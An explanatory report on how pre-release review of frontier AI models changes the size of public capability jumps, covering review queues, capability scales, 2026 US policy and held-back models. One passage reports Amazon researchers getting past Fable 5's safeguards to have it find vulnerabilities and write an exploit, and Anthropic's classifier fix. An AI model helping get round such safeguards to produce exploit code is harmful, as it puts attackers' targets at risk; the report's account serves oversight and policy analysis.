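# How pre-release review of AI models affects the size of public capability jumps

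## What are review queues and public capability jumps?

Pre-release review means testing an AI model before the public can use it. A government body, an outside evaluator or the developer's own safety staff may do the testing. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable systems of their day. Suppose a developer finishes such a model on 1 March. Government testers have it for a month, selected companies have it for another month, and the public gets it on 1 May. During those two months, the developer's engineers use the finished model themselves and continue training a successor, which by May is already better than the model being released.

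The public might then see the same series of models as before, each two months late. But the developer might also decide in April that the March model is no longer worth releasing and send its successor to the testers instead. The public would then see one large jump instead of two smaller ones, even though progress inside the lab had not changed. The question is how often review has that effect, and under what conditions.

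A review queue forms when models have to wait for review. If testers have two submissions but only one free team, one submission has to wait. A single model can also queue if several reviewers must assess it one after another.

### From training to public release

Training a large model begins with pretraining, in which the model spends weeks or months learning to predict text and other data. In post-training, the developer then rewards it for correct answers and useful behaviour. The developer saves copies along the way and eventually picks one to send to reviewers. This copy, called the frozen version, stays unchanged while training of later versions continues. Reviewers need a fixed version because testing one version gives only weak evidence about the next. If they find a fault and the developer repairs it, they may have to repeat part of the testing.

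Delays can begin before a lab has a model to freeze. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January for reasons of security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). The company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Neither wait is a review delay, which is the time that review adds between freezing a version and releasing it publicly. A review delay by itself holds back only the best model available to the public, whereas postponing a training run also holds back the lab's own best model.

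Once a frozen version exists, the developer can immediately use it to write code or run experiments while its own safety staff test it. Outside testers may get it at the same time or later. They test, for instance, how well it can break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. The order of these reviews affects how long the model is held. If the developer's own tests take 10 days, a private evaluator needs 20 and a government body needs 30, serial review, where each reviewer waits for the one before, holds the model for 60 days, while parallel review, where all three work at once, holds it for 30.

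Trusted-partner access often comes next. Selected organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model before the public does. They can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same tool. The capabilities available to everyone else do not change during this stage.

| Stage | What can cause waiting | Who can use the model |
|---|---|---|
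| Before training | The developer postpones the run | Nobody |
| Frozen version and internal use | The developer's own safety tests and repairs | The developer |
| Outside testing | Busy testers, long tests, disagreement over repairs | The developer and the testers |
| Trusted-partner access | Partners need time to repair their systems | The developer, the testers and the partners |
| Public release | Shortage of computing capacity, commercial timing | Anyone |

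The last row makes review delay hard to measure. A model released three months after the freeze may have spent one month in review and two waiting for enough chips to serve customers. Outsiders usually know little more than the release date.

### Jumps, discontinuities and gaps

The public frontier is the most capable model that the public can use at a given time. This includes models that anyone can pay to use, but not models that only invited firms can use. A public capability jump is the increase, on a stated scale, when a new release beats the public frontier. The release interval is the time between successive public releases.

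A long interval tends to produce a large jump even when nothing unusual has happened. Suppose the best public score has risen by one point a month for years and now stands at 100, and each model spends the same time in review. If the next model comes out after two months and scores 102, the jump is two points. If it comes out after eight months and scores 108, the jump is eight points, which is what the trend predicts for eight months.

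A jump is a discontinuity only if it is well above what the earlier trend predicts for the time that has passed. The excess over the trend is *J* − *rT*, where *J* is the jump, *r* is the earlier rate of progress and *T* is the release interval.

| Months since the last release | Jump | Trend predicts | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

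The five-point jump after one month is smaller than the eight-point jump after eight months, but only the five-point jump exceeds the trend. How much excess counts as "well above" is a matter of judgement, because real scores scatter around any trend line. An excess of one point means little if releases commonly land two points above or below the line.

So "review makes jumps larger" and "review causes discontinuities" are separate claims, and evidence for one need not support the other. Larger jumps may still matter a great deal even if review causes no discontinuities. A hospital or school would still face eight months of progress at once, even if the new model's capabilities were on the existing trend line.

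The internal–public gap is the difference, in months or in capability, between the best model a developer uses internally and the public frontier. In the same example, a lab whose best internal model scores 109 on the day before the eighth-month release is nine points ahead of the public frontier, or nine months at the prevailing rate. The release the next day cuts the gap to one point. Because the gap grows between releases and shrinks at each one, a figure for it means little without a date. A competitor's release also narrows the gap for a lab that has released nothing, because it raises the public frontier. The gap can be negative for a lab that has fallen behind.

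Months and capability can also come apart. If a lab's progress speeds up, a steady three-month gap covers more and more capability.

### Two scales for measuring a jump

All of this assumed a ready-made score. There are two common ways to get one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. It addresses the problem that old benchmarks become too easy for new models, while old models score close to zero on new benchmarks. Epoch's statistical model gives each AI model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The expected score is an S-shaped function of *a*(*C* − *D*). It is near zero when the test is far too hard for the model, half marks when capability equals difficulty, and near full marks when the test is far too easy. Epoch fits all these values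 together. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare two models that never took the same test. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, so models should be compared by the difference between their scores, not by percentages.

The evaluation group METR uses a measure that is easier to picture, called the time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the AI model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person ten hours, though the model itself may take more or less time. The same model's horizon is shorter at an 80% success rate.

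The choice of scale changes how big a jump looks. If the time horizon of the best public model went from 2.5 hours to 10 hours last year and goes from 10 to 40 this year, each step is two doublings, but the later one is four times as large in hours. It also looks like a discontinuity, because a straight line through last year's figures predicts only 17.5 hours. On a benchmark scored in per cent, the later step can look smaller instead. Two equal steps in capability might lift a score from 50% to 88% and then to 98%, because the test runs out of hard questions.

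Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so they are best measured in doublings, and a discontinuity that appears only when they are measured in hours is suspect. The combined scales can hide a large jump in a single skill. A model that improves greatly at hacking and modestly elsewhere will show a modest rise on the ECI, even though hacking may be what its reviewers are worried about.

### The rules as they stand in December 2026

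Federal review of AI models in the United States is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, runs the longest-standing arrangement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and that it had already renegotiated the agreements Anthropic and OpenAI first made in 2024. The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after public release. The article mentions neither a fixed testing period nor a power to stop a release.

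On 2 June 2026, the White House issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that introduced a time limit on pre-release review. It directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government select together. Nothing in the order may be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance.

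The order's 30 days are the maximum for one stage, so the common shorthand "a 30-day review before release" is not quite accurate. Trusted-partner access follows, and the order sets no length for it and no date for public release, so the whole delay could be much shorter or much longer than 30 days. The government can decide whether a model is covered while it is still being trained, so that decision need not add to the delay. The threshold concerns only cyber capability, and the order does not limit what a developer does with its own model before release.

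An earlier draft of the order set a window about three times as long. President Trump had intended to sign that draft, which allowed 90 days, on 21 May, but he rejected it after speaking with his former AI adviser David Sacks, according to a Politico report cited in LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. Before the draft appeared, some administration officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines before sale. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that both the draft and the signed order forbid that approach.

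The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the framework. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House also did not disclose the testing metrics or the date when companies would begin using the framework. On 10 September the text was still unpublished, according to CBS News. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) finds that the order contains no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for choosing trusted partners. So when a model comes out late, outsiders often cannot tell whether the government was still reviewing it or the developer was not ready.

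Review may also be stricter in practice than in the order's text. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) remarks in passing that a proposed licensing law would in effect formalise what the administration already does. It gives no evidence for this, and the order suggests otherwise, but a developer that depends on government goodwill may well treat a voluntary review as compulsory.

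On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of oversight: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to later laws. Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, did not sign.

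A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, now follows up on the accord and has agreed dates with the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the four layers, as described, requires a model to wait for a set period before release. The audits could become another step before release, or the auditors could examine a company's procedures while its models are released on schedule.

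According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the old abbreviation remains in use, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

Elsewhere, laws require documentation more than delay. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, and assess and reduce its most serious risks, but it does not require approval before release. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while government bodies check their claims, and notes that it has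 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A developer with its documents ready could comply with the California law without delaying the release of a finished model.

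## When does a review delay make jumps larger?

Review can enlarge a public capability jump only by changing which versions the developer releases. Some simple arithmetic shows when that happens.

### The staircase

Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by *g* points a month. The developer freezes a version every *T* months and releases each version *D* months after freezing it. Each public jump equals the internal improvement between two freezes, *gT*, so its size doesn't depend on *D*. If *D* is the same for every version, releases are also *T* months apart, and a longer delay makes them all later without changing the interval between them.

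A constant review delay widens the internal–public gap but leaves the jump unchanged. On release day a version is already *D* months old, so the developer's best internal model is *gD* points ahead of it. The gap then grows for another *T* months, reaching *g*(*D* + *T*) just before the next release. The delay therefore raises both the low point and the high point of the gap by *gD*.

If *g* = 2 ECI points a month and *T* = 2 months, each jump without review is 4 points, and the gap grows from 0 to 4 between releases. If each version then goes through a one-month review, and reviewers can start as soon as it is ready, the jump is still 4 points but the gap grows from 2 to 6.

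A constant review delay doesn't change the size of any jump, whatever scale is used to measure capability, because the public still gets the same models in the same order. This holds even if no measure of AI capability has equal intervals, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. With unequal intervals, one more point may mean a larger improvement in one part of the scale than in another.

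Two points a month is a round figure for *g*, and probably too high. It comes from Epoch AI's finding that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average 8 points and four months behind the best closed ones. Dividing 8 by 4 gives 2, but Epoch calculated the two figures separately, and on a stricter definition of catching up the lag is six months, which gives 1.3. Measured directly in Epoch AI's data, the public frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 a month. Between then and June 2026 it rose in twelve steps, which averaged 2.2 points and came about seven and a half weeks apart. Every jump and gap in the staircase is proportional to *g*, so at 1.2 points a month they would all be about 60% as large, and the comparison between kinds of review would not change.

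### When reviewers take one model at a time

With one-month reviews and a new version every two months, reviewers always finish before the next version arrives, so it makes no difference whether they can handle several at once. It starts to matter when a review takes longer than *T*, the interval between versions. Suppose a review takes three months. If reviewers can work on two versions in parallel, the public still gets 4 points every two months. If they can't, the developer has a new version ready in month 2 while the reviewers are busy until month 3, and it has to decide what to do with that version.

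The developer could wait to freeze the next version until the last one clears review. It then freezes a version every three months instead of every two, and the jump grows from 4 points to 6. Under this serial review, the jump is *g* times the longer of *T* and *D*. The extra two points come from the reviewers' lack of capacity, because the same three-month delay adds nothing to the jump when versions are reviewed in parallel.

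Or the developer could keep freezing a version every two months and submit its newest one whenever the reviewers are free. They finish the month-0 version in month 3 and then review the month-2 version until month 6. By then the developer has frozen both a month-4 and a month-6 version, so it skips the month-4 version and submits the month-6 one. The public goes straight from the month-2 version to the month-6 version, a jump of 8. The next jump is only 4, because the newest version in month 9 is the one from month 8. Jumps of 8 and 4 then alternate, and the average is 6 again.

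If a developer releases every version, its jumps stay at 4, but its backlog keeps growing and each version waits a month longer than the one before. After two years, the best public model would be ten months old. Withdrawing the version under review whenever a better one is ready is worse, because the three-month review restarts every two months and no version is ever released.

| Review (*g* = 2, *T* = 2) | Months between releases | Jump | Gap between releases |
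|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 0 to 4 |
| One month, parallel | 2 | 4 | 2 to 6 |
| Three months, parallel | 2 | 4 | 6 to 10 |
| Three months, serial, next freeze on clearance | 3 | 6 | 6 to 12 |
| Three months, serial, waiting version dropped | 3 | 8 and 4 in turn | 6 to 14 |

The six-point jumps are exactly on trend, so they are not discontinuities. When the developer drops waiting versions, the releases alternate between two points above the trend and two points below it, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary scatter.

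When several reviewers work in sequence, a developer can release more often if reviews of different versions overlap. In the earlier example, the developer, a private evaluator and a government body need 10, 20 and 30 days respectively, so one version takes 60 days to pass through all three. But if the developer starts testing the next version while the government is still reviewing the current one, a version can clear every 30 days. The slowest reviewer then limits how often the developer can release, which affects the size of each jump, while the 60-day total determines how far the public is behind.

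### When reviews are expensive

A developer can also choose *T* for itself, and it has a reason to submit less often if each review is costly. Let *K* be the fixed cost of one review, such as staff time, paperwork and computing for the testers. Let *h* be the developer's loss, mainly in sales, from holding back one point of improvement for one month.

Submitting a version every *T* months costs *K*/*T* a month in reviews. Meanwhile the unreleased improvement climbs steadily from 0 to *gT* and drops back to 0 at each release, so it averages *gT*/2 and costs *hgT*/2 a month. The developer wants the smallest total:

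*K*/*T* + *hgT*/2

A longer interval makes the review bill smaller and the lost sales larger. The total is lowest where its slope, −*K*/*T*² + *hg*/2, is zero. That gives

*T* = √(2*K*/*hg*), and a jump of *gT* = √(2*Kg*/*h*).

Because *K* is under a square root, quadrupling the review cost doubles the jump. Suppose each point of unreleased improvement costs the developer $1 million a month and a review costs $4 million. With *g* = 2, the best interval is two months and the jump is 4 points. If the review costs $16 million, the best interval is four months and the jump is 8 points. Shops use the same calculation to decide how much stock to order at a time, with a delivery charge in place of the review cost.

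This formula doesn't include the delay either. A constant delay keeps another *gD* points unreleased at all times, which costs *hgD* a month however often the developer submits. The developer can't shorten the delay by releasing less often, so it has a reason to save up improvements if review is expensive, even when it is quick, but not if review is slow and cheap. The formula also leaves out any part of the review cost that grows in proportion to the improvement under test, because ten points of improvement cost the same to test in one batch as in five.

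The effect may still be modest in practice. *K* also includes a release's other fixed costs, such as final post-training, the launch and moving customers over. If review raises *K* by a tenth, jumps grow by about 5%. Jumps would double only if review cost three times as much as everything else in *K*. The developer also loses little by missing the best interval. In the example with the $4 million review, releasing every three months instead of every two raises the total cost by only 8%, so a rival's launch or a shortage of chips could easily matter more to the timing.

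The weakest assumption is probably that *h* is constant. A developer far ahead of its rivals may lose few customers by waiting, whereas one that has just fallen behind could lose some every week. If *h* quadruples, the preferred jump halves. Competition therefore discourages batching, at least among developers who can release something better than what is already on the market.

### New rules, abandoned rules and uneven delays

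The cases so far assume that review is already routine. When a review rule first takes effect, the next release looks like a slowdown. Suppose a developer has been releasing each version on the day it freezes it, in months 0, 2 and 4, and a three-month parallel review becomes compulsory in month 5. The version frozen in month 6 comes out in month 9. The public has waited five months instead of two and gets the usual 4-point gain, where the trend predicts 10. Releases then come every two months again, but they stay six points below the earlier trend.

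Suddenly ending a constant review delay can cause a large jump. Suppose the government abandons the review in month 12, just as the developer freezes a new version. The best public model at that point is the version frozen in month 8 and released in month 11. The developer can release its newest version immediately, so the public frontier rises by 8 points one month after the previous release, when the trend predicts a rise of 2. This is a discontinuity by any reasonable standard.

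*Cruxes for overhang*, an AI Impacts post about limits on the computing power developers may use for training, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that such a limit leads to rapid progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades it and developers can largely catch up to where they would have been. Catching up might be difficult after a limit on training, but it is immediate after a release delay because the better model already exists.

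Delays can also differ from one model to the next. As long as versions come out in the order in which the developer froze them, the jumps stay at 4 and only the intervals become uneven. If one version's review takes a month and the next one's takes two, they come out three months apart instead of two. A jump grows when a later version comes out before an earlier one. Suppose the version from month 2 needs four months of review, perhaps because testers found a fault, and the version from month 4 needs only one. The later version comes out in month 5 and the earlier one in month 6. The public goes directly from the month-0 version to the month-4 version, a jump of 8, and the delayed model does not advance the frontier when it comes out.

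A later version can clear review before an earlier one only if the earlier version's delay is longer by more than the time between the dates the two were frozen. If versions are frozen two months apart and delays range from two weeks to two months, this never happens, because the delays differ by at most about six weeks. Waiting times in any busy queue vary randomly, which can widen the range of delays.

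### Faster progress

Jumps can grow without any review. If *g* rises from 2 to 3 points a month and the developer still freezes a version every two months, jumps grow from 4 points to 6. A three-month serial review adds the same 2 points.

Epoch AI estimates that progress on the ECI was 6 points a year among models that do not reason step by step before answering, and 14 points a year among the reasoning models that have led since late 2024. With the same time between releases, the faster rate alone would make jumps 2.3 times as large. Epoch AI's report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found an acceleration on three of four capability measures, so the change is not specific to the ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presented the method behind the index, which does not assume how capability grows over time, and showed that it can detect rapid accelerations.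 Anyone who compares jumps before and after a review rule has to account for this acceleration, or they may attribute to the rule an increase that would have happened anyway.

Acceleration also changes the central result slightly, because a model released after a three-month delay contains progress from at least three months earlier, when growth was slower. If *g* rises by 0.1 every month, the delay makes the jump on any given date 0.6 points smaller than it would have been without review. The gap between the public and unreleased models widens, because the months of progress the public is missing are always the latest and fastest. A developer that uses its unreleased model for research might raise *g* further.

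### Several developers

The public frontier is the best model that any developer has released, so it can keep rising while one developer waits. Suppose two equally good developers, A and B, each freeze and release a version every four months, A in months 0, 4 and 8 and B in months 2, 6 and 10. The public frontier then rises 4 points every two months, whereas with only one of them it would rise 8 points every four months.

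Now suppose reviewers hold A's month-4 model for three months. B releases its next model on time in month 6. The last release was B's own model in month 2, so the frontier rises by 8 points at once instead of in two steps of 4. A's model is already out of date when it arrives in month 7. With four developers releasing a month apart, the usual step would be 2 points, and the same hold on one model would merge two of those steps into one of 4. The more rivals there are at about the same level, the less a delay to one of them increases the size of the jump.

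Rivals have split jumps in this way. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro led the ECI with 150.3 points in October 2025, and its GPT-5.2 Pro reached 155.1 in December. Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1, in November, so the public saw jumps of 2.8 and 2.0 points instead of a single jump of 4.8.

The same scores show roughly what delaying one release might do. Suppose a review had delayed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, by three months. Assuming Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, the frontier would have stayed at GPT-5.4 Pro's 158.6 until then and risen to Fable 5's 162.5. The public would have seen one jump of 3.9 points instead of jumps of 3.2 and 0.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro would have come out in July without raising the frontier.

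Most leading models are soon overtaken by a rival's model or by their own developer's next one. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between GPT-4 and June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks, although some lost the lead by differences within the margin of error. GPT-4 led for 352 days, but Claude 3 Opus raised the frontier by only 0.3 points when it passed GPT-4, because Anthropic had only just caught up. When there are several developers, a long interval between leading models can therefore end in a small jump.

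The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this history as one of faster but smaller jumps. Jumps did become smaller after late 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, each raised the frontier by more than 6 points. No later step up to June 2026 was larger than 3.2 points. But the description is wrong if the comparison is with early 2024, when the steps were between 0.3 and 1.2 points.

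A rival model can fill the gap left by a delayed one only if it is nearly as capable. In the autumn of 2026, several leading models were that close. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Fable 5.1, and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5. If reviewers had delayed any one of these models, the public would still have had another nearly as good.

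That protection disappears when reviewers hold every developer's models until the same day. Suppose developers A and B can release nothing between months 3 and 8. In month 8, A releases the version it has just frozen, and the frontier rises by 12 points in one step. Without the hold, it would have risen in three steps of 4 points each. If review instead delays each model by three months, the jumps come three months later but stay the same size.

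### Holding releases and holding training

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for each lab to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. A lab would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in response and wrote that he was eager to work on shared measures, but also listed drawbacks of using loss.

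A limit of this kind would hold back the labs' own models as well as the public ones, so no rival could fill the gap and no lab would build up a stock of better, unreleased models. What happens when the labs pass the milestone depends on how quickly they can make up the lost time. AI Impacts describes two extremes: progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, or it returns to the curve it would have followed without the pause. It argues that the truth is somewhere in between. Labs can keep improving their methods during a pause, but they would miss what they would have learned from the training runs they skipped.

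If *c* is the share of lost progress that a lab recovers by its next release, a training pause of *P* months makes that jump *g*(*T* + *cP*). If *g* and *T* are both 2, the jump after a three-month pause is 4 if the lab recovers none of the lost progress, 7 if it recovers half, and 10 if it recovers all of it. Ordinary pre-release review has nearly the same effect as full recovery, because training continues during the review. AI Impacts makes the same distinction, noting that a lab that stops only deployment can still learn how to build better models, to the extent that it learns from training rather than from its users.

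### How far behind can the public fall?

If every leading American developer held its models back, other developers would still release theirs. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. If the gap stays in that range, American developers would have to hold their models back for at least four months before a Chinese model could take the lead.

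Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were three months, or about 7 ECI points, behind the frontier. For January to May 2026, its estimate was four months, or 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. Epoch AI measured the time lag by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the latest date on which the frontier was not significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score higher than the frontier did, the four-month lag becomes six months.

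Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at five ECI points on 1 September and noted that it resets in each release cycle. The newest figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measured how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

The lag may be longer for cyber skills, which concern American reviewers most. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on a version of the ECI for cyber skills and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the older GLM-5.2 and found it four to seven months behind. It did about as well as a four-month-old closed model on narrow tasks, but only as well as a seven-month-old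 one on longer simulated attacks. AISI's earlier tests had shown a lag of six to ten months. The lag was about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

In the staircase, the open-weight lag limits the size of the jump. Suppose open-weight models are four months behind closed ones and improve at the same rate, 2 points a month. If all closed developers stop releasing models, open-weight models catch up with the last closed releases after four months and then surpass them. When the closed developers release their newest models after eight months, these are 16 points better than their predecessors but only 8 points better than the best open-weight models. A hold of one or two months ends well before open-weight models catch up. Open-weight models therefore do little to limit the jumps from ordinary review, though they could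 limit those from a long moratorium.

The ceiling is also higher than the published lags suggest, because they compare open-weight models with *released* closed models. If a closed developer froze a model three months before releasing it, an open-weight model that matches it four months after release is seven months behind, and further behind whatever the developer has built since. Epoch AI notes that leading labs do not always release their best models, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. Both points suggest that its estimate of the lag is too low.

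Longer reviews of closed models would shrink the measured lag between closed and open-weight models. If closed models spent two more months in review and open-weight models did not, a four-month lag would become a two-month lag even if no open-weight developer had improved. Open-weight developers might even slow down, because some train their models on the answers of stronger released models and cannot do so while those models are in review.

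## What happened to the models held back in 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI both kept frontier models from the public in 2026, in two cases because the US government intervened. The holds with known dates lasted 13 to 63 days. None of them clearly increased the size of a jump in the public frontier, mainly because a rival's model of similar strength was already available or arrived soon afterwards.

### Claude Mythos Preview

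Anthropic began using the first version of its Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI Futures Project. On 7 April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to more than 40 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source code.

According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, Anthropic itself decided to hold the model back, without a government request, because it could both find software vulnerabilities and write the code to exploit them. In 83.1% of test cases, the model on its first attempt reproduced a vulnerability and wrote code showing how to exploit it. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous capabilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Anthropic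 had been testing it internally and with a smaller outside group, and the testers' feedback persuaded the company to limit the launch. Anthropic therefore skipped a general release of this version, which is one way a hold can make a public capability jump larger.

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. On 9 June it released two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers (smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation) to block dangerous hacking requests. If Fable 5's release ended the hold, the hold lasted 63 days from the announcement and 105 days from the first internal use. The AI Futures Project post, from late June, instead treats Mythos as still unreleased after four months. That is also defensible, since the public got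 the underlying model but not its full hacking ability.

Anthropic seems to have spent the time mostly on safeguards. It said in April that it would try new safeguards on its less powerful Opus models first. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the June launch. It also released Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Opus 4.8 on 28 May, so customers still got two smaller upgrades during the hold.

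### Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 was already public when the government's export controls cut off public access to it. The AI Futures Project post instead lists it among the models whose deployment those controls delayed.

The government imposed the controls on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch. They required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put the interruption at 18 days, counting to the day the controls ended, but users waited 19 days for Fable 5 to return.

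The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic tested the same tasks on older and weaker models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could produce the exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers no new capability. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a large commercial stake in the dispute, but researchers from CAISI, the government's testing body, also examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both extremely strong.

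To get the model back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" suggests a licensing system, which the executive order of 2 June explicitly does not authorise.

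The suspension had little effect on the public frontier. While Fable 5 was suspended, the best public model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 161.7 on the ECI, compared with 162.5 for Fable 5. The frontier therefore fell by 0.8 points on 12 June and rose by the same amount on 1 July. A recall like this can build up unreleased capability only if the developer has a better model to release when it ends, and Anthropic brought back the same model.

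### GPT-5.6

On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it was limiting the preview at the government's request, that it had told the government who was taking part, and that it planned a general release "in the coming weeks". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, but didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default. It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement was, since the same government had forced a competitor's model offline two weeks earlier.

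The hold ended on 9 July, when OpenAI publicly released all three versions of the model, called Sol, Terra and Luna. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

The public preview lasted 13 days, but the full review delay was probably longer. Before the preview began, OpenAI had spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses and had shown the government what the models could do. One outside tester said on launch day that he had been using GPT-5.6 for months, but he may have had earlier versions, so we can't tell from his remark when OpenAI froze the model.

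GPT-5.6 did not raise the public frontier. Its strongest version, Sol, scores 161.1 on the ECI, slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5. Sol scores 2.4 points higher than the ordinary GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released 77 days earlier, but even that gain is no larger than usual, since the general trend of 14 points a year would give 3.0 points in that time.

### What did Anthropic pause in November?

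On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay describing several delays, and some reports did not distinguish between them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a delay to the model's public release. Nolan (2026) also referred to a release pause in the headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

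Anthropic's six-week delay applies to a training run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes, "We therefore delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, also describe it as a training delay. Rojas adds that it doesn't affect the models already on sale.

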